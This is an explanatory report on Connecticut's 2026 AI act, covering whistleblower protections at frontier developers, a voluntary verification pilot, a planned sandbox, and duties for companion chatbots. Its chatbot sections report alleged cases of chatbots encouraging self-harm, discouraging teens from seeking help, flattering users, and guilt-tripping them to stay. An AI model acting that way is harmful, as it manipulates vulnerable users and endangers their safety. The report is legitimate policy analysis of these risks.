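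Connecticut's older whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, is clearer and forbids an employer to dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise an employee for reporting an actual or suspected violation of the law to a public body, unless the employee knows that the report is false. It also lets the employee sue, which section 2 does not expressly do. The employee must sue within 90 days of the penalty or of the final decision in any administrative process, whichever is later. An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and benefits, and the court may add legal costs, but the statute allows no other compensation.

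Releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. If it does not, and the biologist has no reason to suspect that it does, the older statute does not protect her when she goes to the Attorney General. The statute would not cover a report to her manager either, because a private company is not a public body. The Attorney General could still act under section 2, but the biologist would have no clear right to sue for her job.

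She might try an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal. According to the case notes in Justia, the older statute rules out such a claim where it provides its own remedy, but it would not cover her report. She could cite section 2 as evidence that public policy in Connecticut opposes punishing people for such reports. The parts of the law on AI subscriptions and chatbots expressly rule out private lawsuits, but section 2 does not. This argument is plausible but uncertain, and a dismissed employee may not want to pay for a lawsuit to test it.

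The fine for breaking section 2 is at most $1,000 per violation, which is 0.0002% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The Act does not explain how to count violations. Even if a court counted a separate violation for each of 300 employees who had received no notice, the total would be at most $300,000.

The Attorney General can also ask the court in Hartford for an injunction, which is likely to worry a company more than the fine. A judge could order a developer to withdraw a policy or set up the missing channel, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. If the state wins, it can recover its investigation costs, expert fees and legal fees, which could easily exceed the fine.

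### How California and New York compare

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and is now in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both laws use the same thresholds as Connecticut's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The table compares their main duties. In the table, "large" means large frontier developers.

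| | Connecticut (section 2) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | Large | Large |
| Public report with each new frontier model | No | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same as California |
| Report of a critical safety incident to the state | No | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large; "reasonable" updates | Large; monthly updates | No |
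| Maximum fine | $1,000 per violation | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers |

A safety framework is a document explaining how the company identifies dangerous abilities in its models, what it does about them, how it protects the weights from theft and when it brings in outside assessors. Neither state prescribes a particular test. The company writes its own framework but must follow it, and the state can fine a large developer that does not.

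New York also requires large developers to file a statement with an office in its Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement must name the company's main owners and a contact person, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Connecticut's Attorney General has no such list of developers, and section 2 does not require a company to tell the state that it has crossed the computing threshold.

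The fines in the table cover different violations. California's $1 million fine applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. It does not apply to breaches of the whistleblower rules, which are in a separate chapter of the law and carry no fine. Comparing what a mistreated employee can do in each state is more useful than comparing the fines, though Freshfields is right that Connecticut's penalty is "modest by comparison".

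California's law is still much stronger on that comparison. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk and reports that the company has broken the law itself, and it prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making either kind. It also names who can receive a protected report, including the state's Attorney General and federal authorities. Connecticut's rule on catastrophic risk names no recipients, so it is less clear whether it covers reports made outside the company.

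California employees who sue also have an easier case to prove. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. Under Connecticut's older statute, the company only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext. California employees who win can also recover legal fees.

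Connecticut's Attorney General can sue a developer over the whistleblower rules and seek a fine, without waiting for an employee to risk a career by suing. This is one advantage over California's SB 53, which relies mainly on employee lawsuits to enforce its whistleblower chapter.

All three states weakened their rules before enactment. California cut its top fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Connecticut's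 Senate removed the duty to investigate rather than cutting the fine, which was already $1,000 in the committee version.

### Is the rule narrow or just weak?

There is a good case for a narrow rule. When a developer publishes a safety framework for California, it does so on its website, where people in Connecticut can read it too. A third state's version would mean more paperwork for the company and probably little new information. Connecticut would also need officials who could understand incident reports about very advanced models, and the Act creates no agency for this.

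The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure and incident reports rather than imposing technical rules or approval before release, because this leaves developers room to experiment. By that standard Connecticut's law is better, since it leaves technical decisions entirely to the developer. But the Reason Foundation also values the information that SB 53 gives policymakers for writing better rules later, which Section 2 of Connecticut's law does not provide.

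Whistleblower protection is also a sensible choice for a state that wants to do only one thing, because employees may learn of a danger before any regulator does and can notice when a company's public statements are wrong. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised SB 53 but credited it with giving employees a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights, all of which Connecticut also does in some form.

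At the General Law Committee's March hearing, state representative Nick Menapace called the whistleblower protections essential to public safety. Connecticut Voices for Children, a research and advocacy group, also praised them, but thought the bar for "catastrophic risk" was extremely high and suggested adding lower tiers of risk modelled on the European Union's AI Act. A risk of 40 deaths or a $900 million theft falls below Connecticut's threshold. An employee who reported such a risk would have to rely on the older statute, and would therefore need to suspect a breach of the law.

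The arguments for a narrow rule explain why Connecticut did not require frameworks or incident reports, but not why its protection for employees is weaker than California's. Connecticut could have required developers to investigate each report and provide monthly updates, and given employees a clear right to sue, without creating a new agency or technical standards. Large developers that follow California's law already have to provide the updates. These omissions matter more than the low fine, because an employee who has lost a job gets nothing from a fine paid to the state.

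The thresholds may also become outdated. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and ordered a yearly review of the definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for the review, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The National Law Review expects California's scope to change as a result. Section 2 of Connecticut's law requires no such review, so its thresholds will stay the same until the state's legislature amends them, unless federal law overrides the section first.

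Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the reporting channels work. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. Connecticut requires no such summary, and developers do not have to tell the state how many reports they receive or how they respond. The public may learn of a dispute only if the Attorney General sues or an employee speaks out.

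## How would outside verification and the testing programme work?

In October 2027, Connecticut will start a voluntary pilot in which private bodies, called independent verification organisations, will assess AI models. A company whose model passes will get a small advantage if someone sues it over an injury.

Section 33 of the Act set up the pilot to run from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a consumer protection law passed as House Bill 5222, repeals that section and sets up a similar pilot in its own section 47, to run from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. HB 5222 received its Public Act number on 19 May (FastDemocracy, 2026), so legislators had already voted to replace section 33 when Lamont signed SB 5 on 27 May. Descriptions of the pilot based only on SB 5 therefore have the wrong dates.

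### Approving the verifiers

An organisation that wants to become a verifier applies to the state's Department of Consumer Protection. It names the harms it aims to prevent and proposes an acceptable level for each risk. It must also propose a way to measure each risk, a target for that measurement, and a method for checking that verified models keep meeting the target. The application also covers the organisation's staff qualifications, governance, and policies for staying independent and avoiding conflicts of interest.

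The department can approve at most five verifiers and must run the pilot with whatever money is available. Each verifier must share data with the department and report to it every year. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) lists the Attorney General as the recipient of the reports, but the enacted text names the department. Each verifier must also have procedures to reassess a verified model, and suspend its verification if necessary, when a company makes a material change to the model's training data, deployment context or intended use.

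Each applicant for the role of verifier proposes its own safety standards, and the department only decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of regulation, describes the verifiers as checking AI products against standards set by the state, which is misleading. Rewriting section 33 also reduced the department's control. Under the old text, the department would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each verifier, fixing the scope of its work and its minimum auditing standards. Section 47 has no such agreement and leaves the verifier to set those minimum standards.

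The Commissioner of Consumer Protection can suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if the verifier is not independent, or if its process is ineffective or misleading. The commissioner can also act if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verifier's programme was meant to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. More broadly, the commissioner can act if the verifier's continued participation would not be in the public interest.

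### What verification is worth in court

A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model. The suit must also concern a specific harm or risk within the scope that the state approved. The evidence is not a defence, so a jury can hear that the model passed and still find the company liable.

In a case brought by the Attorney General or a state agency, the company cannot introduce its verification as evidence, and the verification creates no presumption, inference or defence.

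A company also loses the benefit in private suits if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misrepresented information to the verifier, or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. The drafting is clumsy, because the whole evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a company, including the ban on using verification against the state. Read literally, this would let a reckless company ask a court to admit the evidence in the Attorney General's case, which a careful company could not do. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research takes the provision to mean that the evidence is inadmissible, and a court would probably agree.

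Suppose the department approves a verifier to assess the risk that a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The verifier asks each model 10,000 questions about medicines and passes those that give 10 or fewer dangerous answers. One company's model gives six and passes. In 2029 a man in Hartford takes a dose the model recommended, and his kidneys fail.

He sues for personal injury. The injury falls within the approved scope, so the company can tell the jury about the verification. His lawyer can reply that he asked about two drugs taken together, whereas the test covered only single drugs. If the verifier had told the company a year earlier to stop the model from answering questions about drug combinations, and the company had not done so, the jury should not hear about the verification.

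If the Attorney General sues the same company for advertising the model as safe, the company cannot use the verification. It probably couldn't use it either if the man sued only because the company leaked his medical questions, since a leak is not obviously an injury or property damage. This is odd, because the pilot's standards are supposed to cover data privacy. The commissioner could also decide that leaving out drug combinations was a material deficiency and revoke the verifier's approval.

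Joining the pilot could even leave a company slightly worse off against the state in court, because the ban covers only evidence from approved verifiers. An audit by an ordinary auditor would be subject to the usual rules of evidence instead.

### The safe harbor that the pilot replaced

The first full draft of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 5* (2026), offered companies much more. Its statement of purpose called for the Attorney General, the Insurance Commissioner and the Commissioner of Consumer Protection to accept applications for "safe harbor programs". The draft had four such programs, covering companies that handle personal data, social media platforms, insurance licensees, and businesses that use AI.

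These schemes would have let a company propose guidelines for itself and others, with an independent assessment at least once a year. Participants that followed approved guidelines would have counted as complying with the law in question, which for insurance licensees meant the state's entire insurance title. A participant whose compliance the programme had certified would also have had at least 10 days to correct an alleged violation before the state could seek a penalty.

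The Connecticut General Assembly's File No. 338 kept only the safe harbor for businesses that use AI, and the Senate then removed that too, though Mondaq still lists it as part of the law. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to take part, because the safe harbor would have limited what the state could do to it, while the pilot in section 47 only affects what a jury may hear. The safe harbor also had an advantage for the public, because the state would have had to invite comments within five days of receiving an application. Section 47 does not provide for public comment.

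### Where the idea came from

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. The government would oversee the regulators to make sure they achieved the outcomes it had set. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains this division of labour with an example from banking, in which the government sets thresholds for consumers' access to credit and private regulators work out how to get banks to meet them. The hope is that private regulators will invent better methods than a government would.

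*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a strong incentive to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for harm, when other people misused its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Connecticut's law has very similar exceptions but offers a far smaller reward. It also lets the private bodies propose the acceptable level of risk, whereas the *Regulatory Markets* proposals leave that to the government.

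Virginia acted first, ordering a study of the idea in April 2026, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as a landmark. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813 (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*), which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). California will designate qualified verifiers, but companies do not have to use one. A pending Ohio bill would have the Attorney General license verifiers (Ohio Legislative Service Commission). Witnesses in favour include Fathom and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the 2020 paper (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*).

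Illinois has gone much further. Large frontier developers there must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The auditors must be financially independent of the companies. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months.

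### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Section 47 does not say who pays the verifiers, so the companies they assess probably will, and a verifier that fails too many models may run out of customers. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be paid from a common fund instead of directly by the companies they evaluate. They also point out that few people are qualified to do the work, and that many of them already work for the leading AI companies, either as staff or as hired evaluators. Connecticut asks applicants for a policy on conflicts of interest and can remove a verifier that is not independent. But the law does not define independence, and nothing in it stops a verifier from earning most of its income from one client.

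Competition could make this worse, because a company can choose the easiest test from up to five verifiers, each with its own idea of acceptable risk. Supporters reply that competition also encourages better methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that having several private bodies avoids the one-size-fits-all rules that a single government regulator tends to write, and it relies on periodic government audits to keep those bodies honest.

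Whether this works depends on the verifiers' incentives. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators that compete to be chosen by AI companies, and recommends that governments reward them except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Connecticut can similarly penalise a verifier by revoking its approval after a harm, but it offers no reward. The model also assumes that companies must work with at least one regulator, whereas in Connecticut a company that dislikes all five verifiers can choose not to take part.

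Measurement is a harder problem, and even an honest verifier would face it. In the medicine example, a model that gives six dangerous answers to 10,000 test questions may well be over the limit of 10. If the questions are a random sample, the usual 95% range for the model's true rate runs from about 2 to 13 per 10,000. With 15 dangerous answers to 25,000 questions, which is the same rate, the top of the range falls just below the limit. A larger test helps only if the questions resemble what people really ask, which is often the most difficult part to get right.

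Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier tested. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and it may need outside verification only for the second use. Section 47 refers to verifying "models", which suggests a broader finding, but its rule on reassessment after a change of deployment context or intended use partly addresses this concern. The section does less to ensure that verifiers have enough access. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted what evaluators could see and given them very little time. Connecticut's verifiers have no legal power to demand information, although they can refuse to verify a company that withholds it.

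Businesses have their own doubts. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* discusses the pilot under the heading "Uncertainty for Developers".

A more likely failure is that hardly any companies take part. Verification could be expensive, and its legal benefit matters only to a company that expects to be sued over an injury. Customers or insurers might ask for it, which would be a better reason to join. The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, which may consider, among other questions, how much of the industry participated. The legislature delayed the start by three months but did not move this deadline, so the evaluation will cover at most 15 months, including the time needed to approve the verifiers. The pilot continues for more than two years after the evaluation is due.

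### The regulatory sandbox

Suppose a start-up has software that renews prescriptions, which ordinarily requires a licensed professional. In a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under lighter rules, the state could let the start-up serve a few hundred patients under supervision for a year, and then decide whether the licensing rule should change.

Section 3 of the Act, which HB 5222 left unchanged, requires the Commissioner of Economic and Community Development to plan a sandbox but does not create one. The commissioner must consult the officials responsible for banking, insurance, public health and administrative services, and recommend legislation by 1 January 2028. The legislature would have to pass another law before any company could use the sandbox. The stated purpose in the enacted text is a competitive business environment for AI, with no mention of safety.

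The commissioner must also contact existing sandboxes in other states about a reciprocal programme. A company admitted in one state might then be able to test its product in another without applying again. This would help a small state like Connecticut, since few companies would apply separately just to reach its 3.7 million residents. But states license doctors, lenders and insurers differently, so relief from a rule in one state may have no equivalent in another.

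Utah has the best-known sandbox. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a "learning laboratory", a name that the first draft of SB 5 also used, and allowed the state to relax particular rules for individual companies by agreement. An early agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Utah's work on the subject contributed to a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. The sandbox also led to a trial, announced in January 2026, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew some routine prescriptions. Utah has made only a handful of agreements, too few to show whether the sandbox attracts companies to the state, which is Connecticut's main aim for its own.

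## What must companies that run companion chatbots do?

From 1 January 2027, a company that offers an AI companion in Connecticut must have a method for recognising users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and must try to stop the chatbot from passing itself off as a person. If the company has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must also guard against romantic and sexual conversation and against specified techniques for keeping the user talking. Sections 4 to 6 of the Act contain these rules.

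Under the enacted text, the chatbot rules begin on 1 January 2027, and the self-harm protocol covers users of all ages. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) is misleading on both points. It lists the rules among rights that begin on 1 October 2026 and describes the protocol as a duty of companies that offer chatbots to children.

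### Which chatbots are AI companions?

Under section 4, an AI companion is an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". There are seven exceptions:

- business chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical help, internal research, education or financial services, if nobody markets them to consumers as companions
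- video game features that can talk only about the game
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to make users emotionally attached
- narrow teaching tools tied to a curriculum
- health care support systems that have no human-like features and do not aim to meet social or emotional needs
- narrow tools for one topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health
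- suppliers of a model to someone else, to the extent that they do not alone decide how it reaches the end user

A romantic companion app is the easy case. It remembers the user, talks like a partner and fits none of the exceptions.

A general assistant with memory is a harder case, and it matters more because far more people use one. It might bring up a father's illness a week after the user mentioned it. The Act does not define "relationship", so the operator could argue that remembering facts is only a convenience. But the test is what the system can do, whatever its maker designed or advertised it for. The business exception covers only chatbots used solely for the listed purposes, and people ask a general assistant about recipes and break-ups as well as spreadsheets, so it is probably a companion. A version that keeps nothing between conversations is more likely to fall outside the definition.

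A shop's customer service bot is exempt as long as it is used only for customer service and the shop does not market it as a companion. The bot loses the exemption if the shop turns it into a "style friend" that chats with customers every evening about whatever is on their minds.

Under the last exception, when one company's app runs on another company's model, the app's maker is the operator. The model's supplier is exempt unless it "solely" determines the use, the interface or the setting, so a supplier that designs the app jointly with its customer may also be exempt. A site where users invent their own characters might try to argue that it does not solely determine the use. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would exempt some of the services that prompted the law.

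The Future of Privacy Forum considers Connecticut's definition more targeted than Nebraska's and Idaho's because it requires a lasting relationship. By contrast, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) groups Connecticut with states whose laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", a phrase that is not in the Act.

The rules protect anyone who uses a companion chatbot for personal purposes while in Connecticut. They cover a visitor from Boston, but not a Hartford resident on holiday in Florida.

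### Duties towards every user

Section 5 bars operators from providing a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for users in danger. The protocol must use "evidence-based methods" to detect anything a user writes or says that clearly indicates a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. It must also include measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging any of these.

When the system detects such a message, it must refer the user to suitable mental health resources, including 988, the national suicide and crisis line. If the user expresses the risk again after that referral, the system must refer them to mental health services in keeping with good clinical practice. The Act does not specify how the two referrals differ, but showing the same telephone number again would be hard to defend, since the second referral would then add nothing to the first.

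The second step also has no time limit. A user who gets the 988 number in January and expresses suicidal thoughts again in November still counts as previously referred. Read literally, the Act requires an operator to keep a record of which users have been in crisis, which is highly sensitive personal data. An operator could avoid keeping this record by giving everyone the more clinical referral from the start.

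The word "clearly" limits the duty to detect. "I want to kill myself" is clear, "everyone would be better off without me" is arguable, and a sudden question about how to give away a pet is not clear. Clinicians would want to follow up on the last two. The Act does not stop operators from following up, but it might not penalize those that fail to.

The operator must also give a referral to a user who says he is about to attack his classmates, but it does not have to warn the classmates or call the police. Whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn is already in dispute in Florida. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has asked a federal court there to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn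 anyone.

Operators must post the protocol prominently on their websites. Outsiders can check it there, but the Act does not require operators to publish how often the system detects or misses a crisis.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human, including when asked, and from contradicting any notice that it is not human. This rule protects adults as well as children. Tobey and colleagues report that several other states have a similar rule only for minors.

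### When must the chatbot repeat that it is not human?

A company must give notices only if its companion would lead a reasonable person to believe that they were talking to a human being, a condition that Hunton also notes. This duty is narrower than many summaries suggest. A realistic voice on the telephone might meet the condition, but an app that calls itself "your AI girlfriend" may never meet it, however attached its users become.

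Where the duty applies, an operator can meet it by keeping a written notice on the screen throughout the conversation. Otherwise, it must give a written or spoken notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24 hours and repeat it during continuous use, at least hourly for users under 18 and at least every three hours for adults. The first option is simpler for a text app because it avoids interrupting users.

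The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that operators may give everyone hourly notices to avoid having to sort users by age. But the notices may achieve little, because many people who grow attached to a chatbot already know what it is. The rules on how the chatbot behaves towards minors deal with attachment more directly.

### Extra duties towards users under 18

Section 6 applies when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. The operator must then have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the companion from:

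- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or illegal use of alcohol or drugs
- discouraging the user from seeking help from a mental health professional or a suitable adult
- having any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction with the user
- offering mental health services, except under strict conditions
- using any of eight manipulative techniques that are intended to prolong the interaction

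Section 6 requires companies to have good enough measures, so one bad reply does not by itself prove a violation. Tobey and colleagues describe a much harsher rule than the one in section 6, under which a company could not offer minors a companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" harmful interactions. That rule would come close to a ban, because almost any large language model is capable of such interactions if someone tries hard enough.

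"Industry standards" is a weak test, however, because the Act does not specify who sets them. The industry is also young, and if most companion apps protect teenagers badly, an operator could argue that it meets the standard by doing the same.

The eight techniques are:

1. prompting the user to come to the companion for emotional support or company
2. excessive praise
3. imitating a romantic relationship or building a romantic bond
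4. feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
5. trying to isolate the user from family and friends, or to make the user rely only on the companion
6. encouraging the user to keep things from a parent or another trusted adult
7. discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user should come back often
8. asking for a gift or purchase as the price of keeping the relationship going

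These are violations only if the technique is "intended to extend interaction", and intent may be difficult to prove. A company can train a model on users' ratings, and the model can learn to flatter because people rate flattery highly, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. Another clause forbids operators to optimise engagement in any way that disregards the other bans. The state could then rely on evidence of what the company measured and rewarded, without direct proof that someone ordered the flattery.

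A companion chatbot may offer mental health support to a minor only if the operator designed it for that purpose, its developers follow clinical best practices, and it is clear who is accountable for any harm. A general assistant does not qualify because it was not designed for that purpose. A chatbot that offers this support must state at the start of every conversation that it is not a licensed professional, and the operator may not market it as a replacement for one. The user and the user's therapist must have easy access to information about its functions, limits and privacy policies.

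Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. The Act does not require a parent's consent before a child uses a companion chatbot, and it gives parents no right to read the conversations.

The Attorney General enforces section 6. The section lacks the sentence in section 5 that rules out private suits, so it is unclear whether parents can sue.

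### What if the operator thought the user was an adult?

An operator has a defence to the bans if, before providing the companion, it knew or had reason to believe that the user was 18 or older. Read literally, this could protect the operator permanently when a user lies about his age at sign-up. Suppose a 14-year-old boy enters a birth date that makes him 21, and a month later mentions his ninth-grade teacher. The operator now has reason to believe that he is a minor, but it could still have the defence because it had reason to believe that he was an adult before it first provided the companion.

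The better reading is that an operator provides the companion anew each time the user returns, so what the operator has learned by then counts. Otherwise "has reason to believe" would have little effect for any user who had once entered a false birth date. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks that operators may have to consider signals in the conversation. The defence does not cover the duty to provide parental tools, but that duty also applies only if the operator has reason to believe that the user is a minor.

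### One evening with a companion app

For example, a 15-year-old in New Haven might sign up for a companion app in January 2027 and give her real age. A reasonable person could take the app's voice for human, and the app has no permanent on-screen notice.

| Time | What happens | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 pm | She opens the app for the first time that day | Tell her that she is talking to an AI companion |
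| 7.20 pm | She complains about her mother | Have measures to stop the chatbot from urging her to keep secrets or to rely on it alone; sympathy is allowed |
| 8.00 pm | She has been talking for an hour | Repeat the notice |
| 8.15 pm | She flirts | Have measures to stop the chatbot from flirting back, even though she began it |
| 8.40 pm | She says that she wants to kill herself | Detect this and refer her to help, including 988 |
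| 8.55 pm | She says so again | Refer her to mental health services in line with clinical best practices |
| 9.00 pm | A second hour has passed | Repeat the notice |
| 9.10 pm | She says that she is going to bed | Have measures to stop the chatbot from acting hurt or lonely to keep her there |

The girl's mother could have used the parental tools to set a one-hour limit, which would have ended the conversation before the girl mentioned suicide. It is not obvious whether that would have been better for the girl.

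The operator does not have to tell the mother what happened at 8.40, and no person has to look at the conversation. Even if the girl ignores both referrals, the operator has complied with section 5 as long as its chatbot does not encourage her.

If she had claimed to be 19 and given no other sign of her age, the company would still have to provide the referrals and the first notice, but the next notice would not be due until 10 pm. The bans on flirting and on pretending to be lonely would no longer apply.

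### The lawsuits behind the rules

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its owner in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the allegations that the chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

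States have brought their own cases. Kentucky accuses Character.AI's chatbots of encouraging users to starve and injure themselves in conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards. A reporter's brief test cannot show that the problem is gone, but it is some evidence that operators can reduce it when they have a reason to.

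Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A coalition of 40 attorneys general then told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. The company chose a buyer on 2 December and said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform would continue under the new owner. The sale includes 21 million user accounts. State regulators are resisting it before a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

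From January, Connecticut's law requires whoever runs the service to have the measures in section 6 for minors in the state, whatever the previous owner promised. The Act does not forbid open-ended conversations with teenagers, so the new owner could allow them again.

The larger group of cases now concerns ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had broken its terms of use. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on another suit, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

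Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, joining Florida, which had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. On the same day, private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs. The group had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI with other lawyers, and California's courts are handling many of those in a single coordinated proceeding.

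The complaints are one side's account, and lawyers choose the worst passages from what may be thousands of messages. The logs record what a chatbot wrote, but it is hard to prove from them that a person who died would otherwise have lived. Still, they strongly support some of the Act's rules, such as the ban on discouraging a child from seeking help, because it is hard to think of a good reason for a chatbot to do that.

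The definition of a companion matters because, if it excluded general assistants, the Act would not cover the product at the centre of most of the recent suits.

### What have researchers found?

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times, which gave 9,000 answers. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the most dangerous group, but in the middle range they did not reliably distinguish riskier questions from safer ones.

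That is fairly reassuring about single questions, but the lawsuits mostly describe conversations that went on for weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The models in the study are also well out of date. An operator that cited such a test as its "evidence-based method" would be showing that its chatbot handles single questions, which are the easier part of the problem.

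In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps. They found that the apps answered around two in five with tactics to stop people leaving, such as guilt or an appeal to the fear of missing out. In experiments, which included only adults, these tactics made people stay longer. The fourth technique on Connecticut's list describes much the same behaviour, so here the legislature was regulating something researchers had observed and measured.

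Many teenagers use companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. A survey like this can't show whether companions make teenagers lonelier or lonely teenagers turn to companions, and most teenagers who use them come to no obvious harm.

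If the 52% figure also held in Connecticut, a secondary school with 1,000 pupils would have about 520 regular users. A protocol that missed a crisis in one of every 500 users would fail about one pupil at that school.

### What are operators already doing?

The biggest companies began introducing similar measures well before the Act. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of serious distress, and in early 2026 it began using software to estimate users' ages. Both companies have gone beyond the Act in places, since it does not require alerts to parents or a ban on open-ended chats.

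The Act mainly prevents these companies from reversing choices they have already made. It probably requires more of small companion apps, which attract fewer lawsuits and less press attention. The Act has no exemption for size, so they will have to find or build a detection system, publish a protocol and provide parental tools.

### Are the rules too vague?

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act does not define "evidence-based methods", "clinical best practices", "disordered eating" or "inappropriate emotional dependence". "Excessively praising" could be added to that list, because a chatbot that tells a girl her essay is excellent may be flattering her to keep her online or may be assessing the essay accurately.

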